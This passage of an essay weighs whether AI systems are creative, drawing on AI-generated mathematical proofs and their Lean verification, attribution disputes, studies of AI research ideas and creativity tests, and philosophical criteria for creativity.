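The most celebrated result does have a Lean proof. It concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the best-known open problem in mathematics, is the conjecture that all the zeros that matter have a real part of exactly 1/2. The manuscript proves that none has a real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had previously ruled out only a sliver that keeps narrowing. Roberts reports in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* that Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said the result would have earned a human "an instant Fields Medal".

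Leech and colleagues report that someone outside OpenAI has repeated the check of this proof. The theorem's statement in Lean is only nine lines long and uses the standard definition of the zeta function, so it probably means what it seems to mean. But this was not one of the cheap, routine results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* lists it among the exceptions to OpenAI's usual procedure and says people edited the text for readability.

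Another manuscript claims that no algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. When Leech and his co-authors wrote, its proof depended on two other new results that nobody had confirmed.

A Lean check also shows only that the proof proves the statement in the code, which may differ from the one in the paper. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for flowing fluids. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the solution took about 88 hours, plus 17 to formalise and verify the proof. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then showed that the Lean proof does not match the written one, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the code probably does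 solve the problem, in which case the model found a different proof from the one in the paper.

Checking is becoming much faster. Quanta Magazine reports that Anthropic's agents took 11 days in September to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, and that in November the company said it could do this in 30 hours. If that holds for new work too, somebody may soon check most of the remaining manuscripts. But OpenAI has held some results back. It says its model has proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics, is mathematically sound. Others can't check this claim yet, because a committee of five physicists is keeping the 1,147-page proof private until it is convinced.

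### Research with no automatic check

Most research can't be checked by running a program. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues took research questions from unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave them to agents based on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering in both cases studied, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A repeat of one case with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two cases are too few to estimate how often agents would succeed, and people who have already answered a question may judge other answers harshly. Still, the agents failed to tell worthwhile results from poor ones, which the scoring program had done for FunSearch.

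It can also be hard to tell who had an idea. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, according to Reuters. The New York Times reported that a group in Copenhagen said it had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If so, Claude may have contributed anything from the main idea to a summary of what the group already knew. A complete record of the conversations would help settle this by showing who mentioned each idea first.

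In 2024, Chenglei Si and his colleagues had 49 researchers in natural language processing write one research idea each, while a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ideas on the same topics. Then 79 researchers reviewed the ideas without knowing which came from people and which from the machine. On a scale of one to ten, they gave the machine's ideas an average of 5.64 for novelty and the people's ideas 4.84.

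In 2025 the team had 43 researchers carry out randomly assigned ideas from both groups. Each spent over 100 hours on the work and wrote a short paper, and other researchers reviewed the results. Scores for the machine's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas, on novelty as well as effectiveness. The machine's lead disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures. An idea for making chatbots more truthful can sound clever when described but have no effect when somebody tries it. So studies that ask people only to read ideas probably overrate machines, at least those of that generation.

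### Creativity tests

Psychologists often measure divergent thinking, the ability to produce many different ideas. In one test, people name ten nouns that are as unlike each other as possible. "Cat" and "parliament" score higher together than "cat" and "dog". In a study published in 2026, Antoine Bellemare-Pepin and his colleagues compared models from around the time of GPT-4 with 100,000 people. GPT-4 scored higher than the average person, but the more creative half of the people scored higher on average than any of the models, and the top tenth were further ahead.

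Another test is to think of unusual uses for ordinary objects. In 2023, Mika Koivisto and Simone Grassini gave it to 256 people and three chatbots, including ones based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The objects were a rope, a box, a pencil and a candle. The chatbots' answers were more original on average, partly because many people gave dull ones, but the best human answers generally matched or beat the chatbots' best.

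Different models also tend to give similar answers. In 2025 Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett gave creativity tests to 22 models and 102 people, and found that the models' answers were much more alike than the people's. The same year, Liwei Jiang and her colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the 1,250 answers were versions of "time is a river" or "time is a weaver". Si's system also repeated itself. Of the 4,000 ideas it wrote on each topic, only about 200 were distinct.

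These findings are consistent with the good average scores. Comparing time to a weaver is quite original if one person does it, but not if a million people get the comparison from their chatbots. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found something like this in 2024 with 293 writers, some of whom could get story ideas from GPT-4. Readers judged the stories written with its help to be more creative, but those stories were also more similar to each other.

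All these studies used models from 2023 to 2025, so they are a poor guide to models from late 2026. GPT-6 Astra sometimes gave different arguments for the same Erdős problem. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom think that its four proofs of conjecture 126 contain three distinct arguments, but that its two disproofs of conjecture 1 are essentially the same.

### How the results compare with the criteria

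Surprise, the criterion Turing discussed, is easy to meet and is weak evidence of creativity. The ten "solutions" of October 2025 surprised people at OpenAI even though they had already been published.

To pass the Lovelace Test, a machine must produce an output that it can repeat and that its makers can't explain. GPT-6 Astra disproved conjecture 74 in all six attempts, so that result was repeatable. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, the quantum computing theorist Yuen describes OpenAI's account of how its model reached one proof as "interesting but opaque". If an explanation must be understandable to a person, results like these seem to pass the test.

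Bringsjord would probably add, as he did for AlphaGo, that people must not already have an algorithm for the task. They do have one for finding proofs in Lean, which is to check every possible text, shortest first, until one is a proof. But this condition would also disqualify every human proof that somebody could translate into Lean. Checking every text is also a poor description of what GPT-6 Astra did. It proved conjecture 126 in about 16 hours in the official test, and there are about 10²⁰⁰⁰ texts of 1,000 characters from an alphabet of 100, which is too many to check in that time.

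The clearest examples are of combining familiar ideas, one of Boden's three kinds of creativity. The mathematician Roman Sauer's favourite trick is to replace one kind of geometrical object with another from a different field. He found it in two of OpenAI's October solutions, to problems he thought "could not be farther apart". In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he calls the solutions "deeply creative". Yuen's case is similar. In 2016 he had proved that if two players sharing quantum entanglement can't always win a certain kind of game, their chance of winning many copies at once shrinks towards zero as the number of copies grows. OpenAI's model proved that it shrinks exponentially. Yuen says its proof starts where his paper stopped and gets further with techniques that specialists in other fields probably know.

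Some combinations deserve less credit than they first received. In August 2026 OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results on long-standing problems. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Some of the originality therefore belonged to other people, though this doesn't make the proofs wrong.

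The party proof, the 512-card collection and AlphaGo's move are exploratory, because each is a discovery within existing rules. Transformational creativity is harder to establish. In November 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof of a conjecture from 1979 about which formulas computers can evaluate efficiently. The standard example compares two formulas that differ only in their signs, such as ad − bc and ad + bc for a table with rows a, b and c, d. Computers can calculate the first quickly for large tables, but the conjecture implies that no fast method exists for the second.

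Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that many of the new results share a framework based on the geometry of tensors, which are tables of numbers with any number of dimensions. If mathematicians adopt the framework and solve other problems with it, it would be a good candidate for work that changes the rules of a field. Anthropic's proof passed three separate computer checkers, but nobody had publicly documented a full review by human experts.

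Deutsch's criterion is the creation of new explanations, and a proof can establish that something is true without explaining why. When mathematicians proved in 1976 that four colours are enough for any map, a computer had to check nearly 2,000 cases, and many readers felt they still didn't understand why the theorem was true. The party proof is short enough to explain its result quite well. But Deutsch mostly has in mind explanations of the world, such as the theory of quantum gravity that he and Altman discussed. The Yang–Mills result comes closest in subject, but it would only give an existing theory a firmer basis. There is no comparable example yet of a machine that found a new physical theory and could explain why it chose the problem.

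Roli and colleagues' criterion, finding new uses for things, needs evidence from the physical world, which the rope and candle test doesn't provide because nobody tries out the answers. In 2023 a Google DeepMind robot called RT-2, asked for something it could use as a hammer, chose a rock. The choice was sensible, but it may not have been a new use, because RT-2's training text probably included many descriptions of people hitting things with rocks.

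In a more impressive experiment from 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell at the University of Sussex used artificial evolution to connect real transistors into an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One successful circuit turned out to be a radio that used the tracks on its circuit board as an aerial and picked up a signal from a nearby computer. Nobody had listed this use of the tracks or given the program any knowledge of radio. Roli and colleagues could reply that the discovery came from the physics of the hardware, not from the algorithm. But a robot's algorithm also works through physical hardware, so the reply would allow robots to find new uses too. One accident with a circuit doesn't show how often that would happen. Nobody appears to have run the stricter experiment of giving a robot problems to solve using objects unlike any it has encountered.

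### Whether people did the creative part

Sceptics can accept all these results and reply that people chose the problems and judged the answers. Adamczewski and Bloom concede part of this, since their test measures solving problems, not finding them. They cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds working out what to prove much harder than proving it.

The point about judging is weaker in mathematics than elsewhere, because Lean can confirm that a proof is correct. People still decide whether the proof is interesting, but they also do this for one another. If a supervisor gives a doctoral student a problem and examiners approve her solution, the solution is still her work. So the reply shows only that machines have mostly done one part of creative work, solving problems. The failure of the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study suggests that choosing problems and judging solutions may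 be harder for them.

People may not have chosen all the problems in the October release. Several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the questions, which were very specific or went against what experts believed, and suspected that the model had posed them itself. Infobae reports that OpenAI did not answer a question about this. OpenAI could clear up the matter by publishing the source of each of the 4,000 problems. Sutherland has also asked the company to publish the problems the model failed to solve, which would show whether the model does better on questions of its own.

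A proper test would have a model propose 200 questions in fields it chose, without a list to start from. Specialists would receive these mixed with 200 questions taken from recent papers by people and rewritten in the same style, and would say which they most wanted answered. Five years later, someone could count how many questions from each set had led to further work. If the model's questions did as well as the others, sceptics could no longer say that machines only solve the problems people give them. They could still say that the model had learned from people's papers what counts as a good question, but human mathematicians learn it that way too.
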